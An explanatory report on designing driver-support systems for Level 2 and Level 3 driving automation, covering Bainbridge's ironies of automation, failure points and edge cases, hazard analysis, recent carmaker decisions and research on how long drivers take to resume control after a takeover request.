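# Designing decision-support systems that keep drivers in control when driving automation fails

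## How driver and car divide the driving, and why drivers struggle to take over

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the driving for a sustained part of a journey. In most cars that have it, a driver must still take over when the automation meets something it cannot handle. A decision-support system is anything in the car that helps the driver decide and act at that moment, including displays, warnings, explanations of what the car is doing, and cameras and sensors that check whether the driver is attentive. How much and what kind of help the driver needs depends first on how driver and car have divided the driving.

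### What the driver must do at Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers, provides the usual scale for describing that division. Its six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself wherever a person could). Levels 2 and 3 are the levels where the car does most of the driving but still needs a driver.

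At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed. The driver watches the road throughout, corrects the car's mistakes, and decides whether the system should be on. *Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the driver's job as "You drive, you monitor." By SAE International's definition, a Level 2 feature can detect and respond to only some objects and events, so the driver has to catch the others.

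At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car does all of the driving under set conditions, including watching the road. The driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, a licensed driver must always be available to do this. SAE International expects the car to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and it calls the state the driver must stay in "receptivity". The driver need not monitor the car, just as a person need not monitor a fire alarm to notice it. Even without a request, the driver should respond if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, but is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. Carmakers have lately retreated from Level 3, though most research on takeovers has studied the handover it requires.

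These definitions describe the role a driver is supposed to play. Under SAE International's terms, a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", the person who takes over when the automation can't continue. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and according to the standard, no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. So a feature's level is no evidence that ordinary people can do what the level requires. *A human factors perspective* (Gerber, Schroeter and Ho, 2023) criticizes the accepted terms for Level 3 for leaving out the human side of a transition on which safety depends. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, still presents SAE's definition as the current consensus. Level 2 has the same gap. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Phil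 Koopman writes that the key to safety is the supervising driver's ability to intervene effectively, which he calls "easier said than done".

### Where the automation stops

Every Level 2 or Level 3 feature has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. One of SAE International's examples is a feature designed to work only when the car is on a motorway in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The edge of the domain can be blurry in practice. A Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines may get across a short faded stretch by using its map or following the vehicle in front, then issue a takeover request when the lines disappear for longer.

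Under the standard, a Level 3 feature must not switch on outside its domain and must detect when it is about to leave it. The standard does not require this at Level 2, where the driver judges whether the road is suitable. This assumes that the driver knows the feature's limits.

Automation can run into trouble even when the road type, weather and speed are all well within its domain. An edge case is a rare situation that the automation was not designed for or has seldom met in training, such as police officers waving traffic off a motorway to clear a crash. The car may have no adequate response. Nobody can list every such situation in advance, whereas a map can show where a motorway ends.

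A failure point is a moment at which the automation can no longer drive safely. The car can warn the driver only if it detects the failure. If a radar sensor breaks in a Level 3 car, the car registers the fault, issues a takeover request and slows down while the driver gets ready. But if every sensor works and the software does not recognise a vehicle standing in the lane, the car detects no error and gives no warning. This is a silent failure, and the driver can notice it only by watching the road. Ford cars running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, crashed in this situation in 2024. SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes momentary lapses that come from the inherent design limits of a Level 2 feature, so under that definition a car that misses a stopped vehicle in this way may not have malfunctioned.

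### Bainbridge's argument

Long before cars could steer themselves, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this sort of standby duty goes badly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by in case of trouble, with some examples from aircraft.

She begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The machine takes the routine work, and the operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection of rare and difficult ones, and designers often give little thought to supporting them.

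Those tasks need skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the expert may do the same, and will find it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or clumsy handling. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it calls for more skill than ordinary operation. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

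The person on standby also lacks a current picture of the process, so if they must act at once, they have little information to act on. Operators of manual plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Drivers are unlikely to solve this problem by paying closer attention. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Also, if the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a human can, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

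Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already in control could do. The problem gets worse as the automation improves, because a system that hardly ever fails gives its operator hardly any practice. She thought the most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that cheaper, unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

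Some parts of the argument apply to cars better than others. The point about loss of skill is probably weaker, since most owners of a Level 2 car still drive by hand on ordinary streets, though they seldom practise emergencies there. The half-hour limit on attention comes from laboratory tasks in which almost nothing happens. A busy road may hold attention for longer, but an empty motorway at night is much more like those tasks. The point about lacking a current picture of the situation is if anything stronger in a car, because a plant operator may have minutes to work out what is going on and a driver often has seconds. For failures that fast and without prior warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead of any reliance on the operator. She thought a plant should not be built if nobody could provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

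### Out of the loop

Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem: a person who has been watching automation performs worse on taking over than one who has been doing the task all along. Lost skill accounts for part of this. The rest is lost situation awareness, which in a car is probably the larger part. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose account of situation awareness is the standard one, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. (They have nothing to do with the levels of automation.)

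If a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, with the automation steering and controlling the speed, a van stopped in its lane 200 metres ahead is only six seconds away at that speed.

- **Perception.** The driver sees the van, and sees a lorry in the next lane.
- **Comprehension.** The driver realises that the van is standing still, where it might have been merely slow, and that the car is not braking for it.
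- **Projection.** The driver anticipates that the car will hit the van in a few seconds and that the lorry will block the next lane until then, so changing lanes is out and the car has to brake now.

A person driving by hand already knows much of this before the van comes into view. They passed the lorry a moment ago, and they know the car is not slowing because their own foot is on the accelerator. A Level 2 driver who has only been supervising may see the van just as early but still lose time at comprehension. The car has braked for every other vehicle that day, so for the first second or two it does not seem odd that it hasn't started braking. A driver can therefore be out of the loop even with both eyes on the road. A Level 3 driver who is reading has to start with perception, so the six seconds must cover all three levels as well as the braking.

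Overreliance makes all of this more likely. It means trusting the automation with more than it can do and watching less than the task requires. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf explain that it arises because drivers cannot see how the system works, so they build their own idea of it from a few encounters and may credit it with abilities it does not have. They cite truck drivers who used a Level 2 feature as if it were Level 3 and let their attention lapse. A driver who borrows or rents a car with fewer features may also, out of habit, leave to it a task that their own car would have done. Koopman adds that manufacturers can have a strong commercial incentive to blur the difference between a supervised system and a driverless one.

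Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss automation bias, in which people do worse with an aid than they would have done without it. For example, a driver might miss an obstacle because the car gave no alert, but would have seen it in an ordinary car. The common explanation is too much trust, but trusting the car less may not be enough to prevent automation bias. They cite one case study of computer aids in health care in which people remained prone to such errors even if they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said that they did not trust the technology. This is a single study from another field, but it is a reason to doubt that warnings in the owner's manual will help much.

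### What support can do, and what it can cost

A decision-support system can help the driver of the car behind the stopped van in five ways. It can keep the driver informed, for instance by displaying the vehicles the car has detected, warn the driver with a sound or a seat vibration, explain that the car is slowing because of a stationary vehicle, recommend braking rather than changing lanes, or act in the driver's place by braking. None of these changes who is responsible for what. SAE International treats warnings and momentary emergency braking as separate from driving automation because they don't change the driver's role, so adding excellent warnings to a Level 2 car doesn't change its level.

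Four of the five also depend on the car detecting either the van or its own inability to cope. In a silent failure it detects neither, so it gives no warning, explanation or recommendation and does not brake. Information is a partial exception. If the display shows an empty lane where there is plainly a van, a driver who looks at both the display and the road can tell that the car has missed it.

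The central difficulty in designing such a system is that support that makes the ride easier can also reduce the watching on which safety depends. Drivers learn to wait for a warning that nearly always comes in time. Bainbridge saw versions of this problem in the aids of her day. She wondered whether operators would learn much from a display so clear that it took no thought, because people remember information better the more they have had to work on its meaning. She granted that such a display always supports fast reactions. She also wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking.

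Drivers may still need support in demanding conditions, so simply offering less is not the answer. Bainbridge reports experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She took this to mean that aid is best used when the workload is high. If that holds for cars, support is most useful in dense traffic or at a confusing junction, and most likely to do harm on long, quiet stretches of motorway, where drivers most like to hand over the work.

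The difficulty remains even as automation improves. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the safety drivers who ride in test vehicles to catch errors. Engineers correct the errors that these drivers easily spot and report, so over time the remaining errors tend to be those that drivers are least able to detect. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system. Her rule for designers was that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but she observed that automatic control tends to hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

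## Listing the failure points and deciding who responds to each

Before choosing any warning or display, a designer needs to list the ways the automation can fail and decide who will respond to each. That decision depends mostly on where in the car's processing the failure arises and whether the car can detect it.

### Where failures arise

Driving automation perceives the road, plans a path and a speed, and controls the steering, motor and brakes to follow the plan. It can fail at any of these stages, or by continuing to operate outside its operational design domain.

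A perception failure gives the car a wrong picture of the road. If mud covers a camera, the image goes dark and the software can register the fault. A failure is much harder to catch when the camera is working normally. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

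In a planning failure, the car recognises everything in front of it but chooses the wrong action. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The person, the pole and the sign are all familiar objects, so a car that confuses the two situations has no obvious sign that its plan is wrong. By contrast, a car that can find no clear path at least detects that it is stuck.

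Control failures come later, when the plan is sound but the car doesn't follow it. Monkhouse's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), gives the example of steering that doesn't account for the available grip, so the car turns less than it should. The car can detect this by comparing its commanded movement with its measured movement, but by then it is already sliding.

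The car can use a map to detect that it is leaving its operational design domain, but only if the map is current. In another of Monkhouse's examples, an out-of-date map leaves the system available throughout roadworks where it should have switched off.

To repair a fault, engineers need to know which stage it occurred in, but whether the car can detect it matters more for designing the driver's support. Silent failures, which the car does not detect, are probably concentrated in perception and planning, where the car often has no independent source to check its output against.

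### How a car can estimate that it is near its limits

The simplest method is to write down the operational design domain as a list of conditions and check them continuously. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 feature that Mercedes-Benz sold on its S-Class and EQS saloons, worked this way. According to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*, the original version worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h, in daylight, on divided highways that Mercedes had mapped, and with a vehicle ahead to follow. Water sensors in the wheel arches tracked how slippery the road was and whether spray was likely to obscure the other sensors. T3 reported that a later version for speeds up to 95 km/h needed the visible road to match the stored map precisely.

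Such checks cover only the conditions someone thought to list. For example, a mattress on a dry, mapped, sunlit motorway violates none of them. Strict checks also make difficult handovers more frequent, because the car hands back control whenever a condition lapses. SlashGear's review *Handing Over Control To Mercedes-Benz's Robot Chauffeur Brought Out Our Trust Issues* reports that Drive Pilot deactivated every couple of minutes as traffic changed.

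A car can also detect possible errors by checking whether its sensors disagree. If the radar registers an object where the camera shows open road, one of them is wrong, and the car can respond cautiously even if it can't determine which. Engineers can also train several models separately, run them on the same image, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. These checks catch errors that the sensors or models make independently but miss the ones they share. For example, models trained on the same fair-weather footage can make the same mistake about a yellow raincoat. Suppose each of two models misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same obstacle about once in a million. If half of the misses come from a shared gap in training data, both miss it about once in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

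The remaining method measures how far the current input lies from anything in the training data. Koopman illustrates what this can and can't do with a diagram that shows training data as two clusters of points, one for dry roads and one for wet roads. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both clusters, and a distance measure should flag it. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between them, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully wet or fully dry. Spilled oil on a dry road is worse because the scene may look like an ordinary dry road. The worker with the stop sign combines familiar things, so a measure that examines each object separately would find nothing unusual.

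The software's own confidence does not reliably fall when it meets something new. Koopman writes that machine learning tends by nature to be over-confident on edge cases, and that getting a driverless car to know when to ask for help is "far from a solved problem". Designers should therefore expect these checks to reduce silent failures but not eliminate them.

### Why fixing known edge cases does not exhaust them

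Koopman argues that collecting edge cases as they turn up and retraining the system on each will not be enough, because rare driving events are "heavy-tailed": a huge number of different events are each so unlikely that they are probably missing from the training data, but together they are too frequent to ignore. He compares the approach to estimating a lottery's payouts from a million purchased tickets. The sample will probably include no prize of a million dollars or more, although those prizes matter most.

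In an invented example, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 km. If there are only ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 km, a test fleet that drives 100 million km meets each kind about a thousand times, and engineers can eliminate the problem by fixing all ten. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion km, the overall rate is the same, but the fleet meets only about 9,500 of them over that distance. Even fixing all of those perfectly reduces the rate of surprises by less than a tenth.

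The fixes may not be perfect either. Koopman points to a report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data directly into driving, because it is hard to work out which new data would remove an unwanted behavior from such a system. New edge cases also appear as the world changes, while engineers are still working on the old ones.

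Koopman uses "edge case" for anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. He counts any mistake not caused by defective equipment as an edge case, so it is true by definition that edge cases cause those mistakes. His substantive claim is that the distribution of edge cases might have too heavy a tail for training to deal with. He accepts that developers don't need to catch every case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that is easily a decade away for robotaxis, if it can be done at all.

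A car arguably doesn't need a separate response for every surprise. Koopman himself says that people cope with things they have never seen before, partly by sensing that something is wrong and reducing their risk to buy time. A car that slows down whenever it is unsure would handle many unlisted cases the same way, but not those in which it registers no uncertainty. The designer of the driver's support should therefore organise the list by what could go wrong with the car's motion ("the car does not brake for something in its path") rather than by the endless things that might be in the path.

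### Monkhouse's hazard analysis

Monkhouse's method is organised in just this way. It answers a weakness in the standard way of rating risk in cars. The international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, treats the risk of a hazard as a function of three things,

R = F(f, C, S),

where f is how often the hazardous event occurs, S is how severe the harm would be, and C is controllability, the ability of the people in danger to react correctly and in time. A hazard that a driver can easily control therefore gets a lower risk rating. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, point out that analysts have always assumed a driver who is part of the control loop and so always aware of the situation. With automation the assumption fails, and a rating that takes credit for the driver's reaction may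 be taking credit for a reaction that never comes.

The thesis builds on STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding how accidents can arise from interactions between a controller, the thing it controls and its surroundings, even when no component has broken. The analyst needs a description of what the feature does and how the driver uses it, the feature's operational design domain, a general model of how driver and automation jointly control a vehicle, and a catalogue of driving skills such as "maintain position in lane" and "avoid obstacles". Monkhouse's running example is Alfa Romeo's Highway Assist System, a Level 2 feature for multi-lane roads that keeps the car in its lane and controls its distance from the vehicle ahead.

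1. **Define the losses and divide the work.** The analyst lists who could be harmed and how, then picks the skills that matter for this feature. For each skill, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping it safe. With Highway Assist, the automation holds the speed, the lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Avoiding obstacles and dealing with a closed lane fall mostly to the driver.
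2. **Find the shared controls.** The analyst draws the control structure and marks the actions that both driver and automation influence. Here there are two, steering adjustment and acceleration (which includes braking).
3. **Find the unsafe actions.** For each shared control, the analyst asks what happens if the action does not come, comes when it should not, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon or goes on too long. This produces 18 unsafe control actions for Highway Assist.
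4. **Ask how each could come about.** Guiding questions cover faults in the controller and its information, the vehicle's physical response, what the driver or the automation perceives and understands, and whether either chooses the right action in time.

One of the 18 is braking too late after the car has asked the driver to take over. The vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary one, and the car issues its request. An analyst who asks Monkhouse's questions finds several ways this can end in a crash. The driver may be startled because they have never had such a request before, or may have stopped paying attention and need time to choose between braking and changing lane. Strong sunlight may wash out a warning shown only on the instrument panel, or the automation may issue the request late or never.

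Other failures arise from the interaction between the car and the driver, and a list sorted by perception, planning, control and operational design domain would omit them. For example, a driver may see an object far ahead, feel the steering wheel move, and conclude that the car is steering round the object when it is only centring itself in the lane. Or the driver may nudge the wheel by accident, and the car treats this as an attempt to take over and stops steering, while the driver believes it is still steering.

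The output is a set of such scenarios and a safety requirement for each. For the accidental nudge, Monkhouse suggests specifying how hard and how long a driver must push to cancel the system, and requiring that the driver can always tell whether the system is steering. The scenarios and requirements then go into the safety case, the structured argument that the feature is acceptably safe.

The method gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether a washed-out warning or a startled driver is more likely. Its last step also depends on the analyst's imagination, although the method narrows what the analyst has to imagine. Monkhouse evaluated it mostly by applying it herself to features at different levels of automation. She also worked through one further case with engineers at Oxbotica, a self-driving software company. She calls the method a proof of concept and says that practising engineers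 still need to test it.

### Four failures and the time they leave

Once a failure is on the list, the designer has to ask who could respond before it is too late. The time to impact is a misleading guide, because braking uses up part of it. If an obstacle is at distance d, the car's speed is v and its deceleration under hard braking is a, the time left in which to notice, decide and begin braking is

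t = d/v − v/(2a).

The table applies this to invented but ordinary scenes, with the deceleration *a* set to 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. For the lane markings, the figure is the time until a 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane crosses the edge if it goes straight where the road bends.

| Failure | Does the car know? | Seconds remaining | Who can act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopped vehicle**, car at 120 km/h | Only if it recognises the vehicle as an obstacle in its lane; otherwise the failure is silent | In view from 200 m: 6 to impact, about 4 to begin braking. Revealed at 100 m when the vehicle ahead changes lane: 3 to impact, about 1 to begin braking | From 200 m, a driver who is watching, or the car if it detects the vehicle. From 100 m, in practice only the car. Remote staff: no |
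| **Work zone** closing the lane, car at 90 km/h | Yes, if the map is current; otherwise only when it recognises the cones | On the map 2 km ahead: 80 to reach it. First seen at 250 m: 10 to reach it, about 8 to begin braking | With 80 seconds, any driver who is awake, the car, and conceivably remote staff. With 10, a driver who is watching or the car; a driver who has looked away, perhaps |
| **Lost lane markings** on a bend of 1,000 m radius, car at 120 km/h | Usually, if the lines disappear; not if it mistakes something else for a line | About 1.2 to the edge of the lane | The car, by steering from its map or the vehicle ahead; a driver already holding the wheel, perhaps. Remote staff: no |
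| **Hidden pedestrian** stepping out 20 m ahead, car at 50 km/h | Not before the pedestrian appears, though it can detect that a parked van blocks its view | 1.4 to impact, about 0.6 to begin braking | Only the car. Remote staff: no |

Remote staff are assigned only to failures that give very early warning. Koopman writes that a remote assistant for a robotaxi may need tens of seconds or longer just to understand the situation. In 30 seconds, a car at 120 km/h covers a kilometre. Remote staff can help when a car has already stopped and its automation can't determine how to continue.

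In the rows with the least time, a driver cannot respond soon enough, whatever the warning sounds like. The designer has to rely on automatic braking or change the situation before it arises. Passing the parked van at 30 km/h raises the time left to begin braking from 0.6 to 1.9 seconds. On the motorway, each extra second of following distance gives one more second to respond after the vehicle ahead swerves away. A car that cannot hold its lane without markings for as long as the driver needs to take over should not be on a road where the markings may be lost.

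The driver's role matters most in the row for a stopped vehicle seen from 200 metres. If the car has missed it, a driver who is watching the road has about four seconds to prevent a crash, but a driver who is reading has no reason to look up.

### A driver who watches or one who may look away

At Level 2, the driver has to catch silent failures, and by Bainbridge's argument the driver is likely to monitor poorly. At Level 3, nobody is assigned to catch them, so the car has to detect nearly everything that matters. Carmakers disagree about which level is the better choice, and several changed their position in 2026.

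In 2024, BMW introduced Personal Pilot, a €6,000 Level 3 option that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* reported in February 2026 that BMW would drop it from the revised 7 Series in favour of a €1,450 Level 2 system. With the Level 2 system, drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but must keep watching the road. According to S&P Global, BMW's head of research and development said in March that demand for Level 3 was not yet high enough to make it profitable, but that the company would pursue it if it became commercially viable.

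In January, trend's *Mercedes bremst laut "Handelsblatt" beim autonomen Fahren* reported that Mercedes-Benz was pausing Drive Pilot because of high production costs and low demand but planned to offer it again in later models. By November, its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, was saying that Mercedes had been too early. Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company now intends to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, where the car drives itself within set conditions without needing a driver as a fallback. Burzer doesn't expect Level 4 in a production Mercedes until after 2030.

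A McKinsey survey, cited in a Reuters report that TimesLIVE carried in February, put the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double that of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Stellantis had already shelved its own programme in 2025. Liability also deters carmakers from Level 3. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, while a law journal article that Reuters cites calls the question murky, but either way the carmaker's exposure grows. S&P Global also says regulation favours Level 2. It reports that the United Nations rule for Level 3 now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but each country has to write it into national law and few have, whereas carmakers can introduce supervised systems widely once they have approval.

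Ford plans an eyes-off system on affordable electric models from 2028, and its design chief, Doug Field, told Reuters that it would start saving drivers time immediately. Honda has announced plans too. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 in Hefei, China, and aims to start deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. Carmakers hope that people will pay for the time they save. In La Nación's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid calls eyes-off driving the turning point at which consumers become more willing to pay, because they no longer have to watch the road.

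General Motors is also aiming for 2028 but rejects the Level 3 (L3) label. Its system will launch on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, for use on motorways. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its product chief Sterling Anderson said in October, as Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, says GM will move directly from systems that need a ready human to systems that don't. His reason is safety. A year earlier, Jacobs, in *General Motors to launch eyes-off self-driving Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reported his view that expecting drivers to be ready at a moment's notice had proven ineffective.

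Anderson's distinction is a good one, but the driver will still be asked to take over at times. By GM's 2025 description, the car will alert the driver before an exit ramp or in a situation that calls for manual control, and will look for a safe place to stop if the driver doesn't respond. Safety doesn't depend on the driver's response if the car can always reach a safe stop. If it sometimes can't, the car will in practice be Level 3, whatever GM calls it. The test vehicles carry duplicate steering, braking and 12-volt power, which a car needs if nobody is there to take over when a control fails.

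Critics of Level 3 doubt that the handover can work. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told Reuters that the car must detect that it needs help, warn the driver and then keep driving for at least six seconds, "probably much more". He would prefer regulators to encourage Level 4 under conditions broad enough to be useful.

The withdrawals don't settle this safety question, because BMW and Mercedes attribute them to price, demand and narrow operating limits. Few people bought the early systems, which ran mostly in slow traffic, so their record provides little evidence about safety at full motorway speed. The systems planned for 2028 are meant to remove the speed limit that made the early ones unattractive, but low speed was also a large part of what made them safe, since a hard stop takes about 17 metres at 60 km/h and about 69 metres at 120 km/h.

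Retreating to Level 2 does not make the driver's task easier, because supervised systems are spreading to harder roads. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reported on 20 November that Mercedes had won approval for a system that drives from start to destination under the driver's supervision, with a broad German launch due in the first half of 2027. On city streets, the driver is responsible for responding when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and has about half a second to start braking.

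## Deciding when and how to ask the driver to take over

For cases where a car detects that it is near its limits, the designer has to decide how early it should issue the takeover request, how much certainty to require first, and whether the driver should hear, see or feel the request. Most of the research concerns timing.

### Takeover time, time budget and takeover quality

Takeover time runs from the request until the driver resumes steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use different end points. Some measure until the driver puts a hand on the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. The review uses the first deliberate input because the time drivers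 take to return their hands to the wheel hardly changes between situations, and the movement may be mostly reflex.

The time budget depends on the car and the road. It is the time the car would take, at its present speed, to reach the obstacle or the edge of its operational design domain. Whatever remains of the budget when the driver takes over is the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time.

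A driver who starts to brake 3 seconds into a 7-second budget has a buffer of 4 seconds in which to avoid the obstacle.

Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car after taking over. Researchers measure it by the hardest braking, the largest steering angle, or the shortest time to collision (the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed). Liang and colleagues counted 38 such indicators and found no agreed standard. The indicators can also conflict. A driver who brakes as hard as possible keeps a long time to collision with the obstacle ahead but may be hit from behind.

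A short takeover time therefore does not prove that the takeover was safe. A driver who swerves one second after the request, without looking in the mirror, has a shorter takeover time than one who looks first and brakes after three seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the cause, because urgent situations provoke both quick reactions and violent manoeuvres.

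The danger can also keep growing after the driver acts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of Level 2 cars on real roads, where drivers often take over without any request. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This is partly because they chose cases where the gap was already closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes take effect. Even so, a test that stops measuring at the driver's first input will often miss the most dangerous moment.

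### How long drivers take

The review builds on Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' (2019) meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They collected 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, participants only had to brake for a red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants had a 60-second countdown and used almost 20 seconds of it.

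Those figures are group averages, and individuals vary more. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
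|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
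| Sound instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The time budget has a large effect on how long drivers take to respond because drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. They are no less able to respond quickly. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the data, a typical driver took 2.15 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away and 3.43 seconds when there was no such pressure. Response times therefore partly reflect what drivers choose to do rather than what they can do, which may also explain why the analysis found no clear effect of age.

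A handheld device slows drivers who are trying to take over quickly, because they have to put it down and move their arms. This can take longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where urgent takeovers can occur, and that a mounted display could be safer.

Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In the 51-study meta-analysis, however, takeover times were about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume, and the paper suggests that busy roads make drivers more attentive. It also associates urgent requests with longer takeover times, again contrary to Zhang and colleagues. Körber's experiment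 is probably the better guide to the effect of traffic because it varied the traffic while keeping the rest of the situation the same, whereas comparisons across studies can mix the effect of traffic with differences in road type or automation level.

Published average takeover times probably make drivers look faster than they will be in their own cars. Of the 129 studies, 92 had the same people drive in several conditions, and practice alone makes a driver about a second faster. An owner may go months without a request and so get little of that practice. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Only five of the studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, but it is hard to say which way that biases the results.

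### How much time experiments have given drivers

Experimenters have most often given drivers 7 seconds to take over. In an early experiment, Gold and colleagues compared 5 and 7 seconds at 120 km/h and recommended at least 7, although drivers' situation awareness was still low. The recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected range from 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers disagree partly because they had different goals. One team wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient and accepted 10 seconds, while another asked older drivers how they felt and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

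Drivers given a longer time budget do not use all the extra time before taking over. In one of the tabulated experiments, average takeover time was 2.98 seconds with a 7-second budget and 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget. Nearly all of the extra 8 seconds went into the buffer, the time left after the takeover, which the driver could use to understand the scene and manoeuvre gently. Across the recommended budgets, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so drivers needed more than twice as long after the takeover as for the takeover itself.

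Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows, levelling off, and then slowly getting worse. The first part is well supported. The decline is less certain, and much of it concerns comfort and efficiency. The most serious safety argument for a decline is that a driver who gets a request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They present the curve as a hypothesis and describe the experiments needed to measure it.

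### The distances involved

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres per second. To give the driver 7 seconds to take over, it must issue the request about 253 metres before the hazard. For 10 seconds, the distance is about 361 metres. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz gave drivers 10 seconds.

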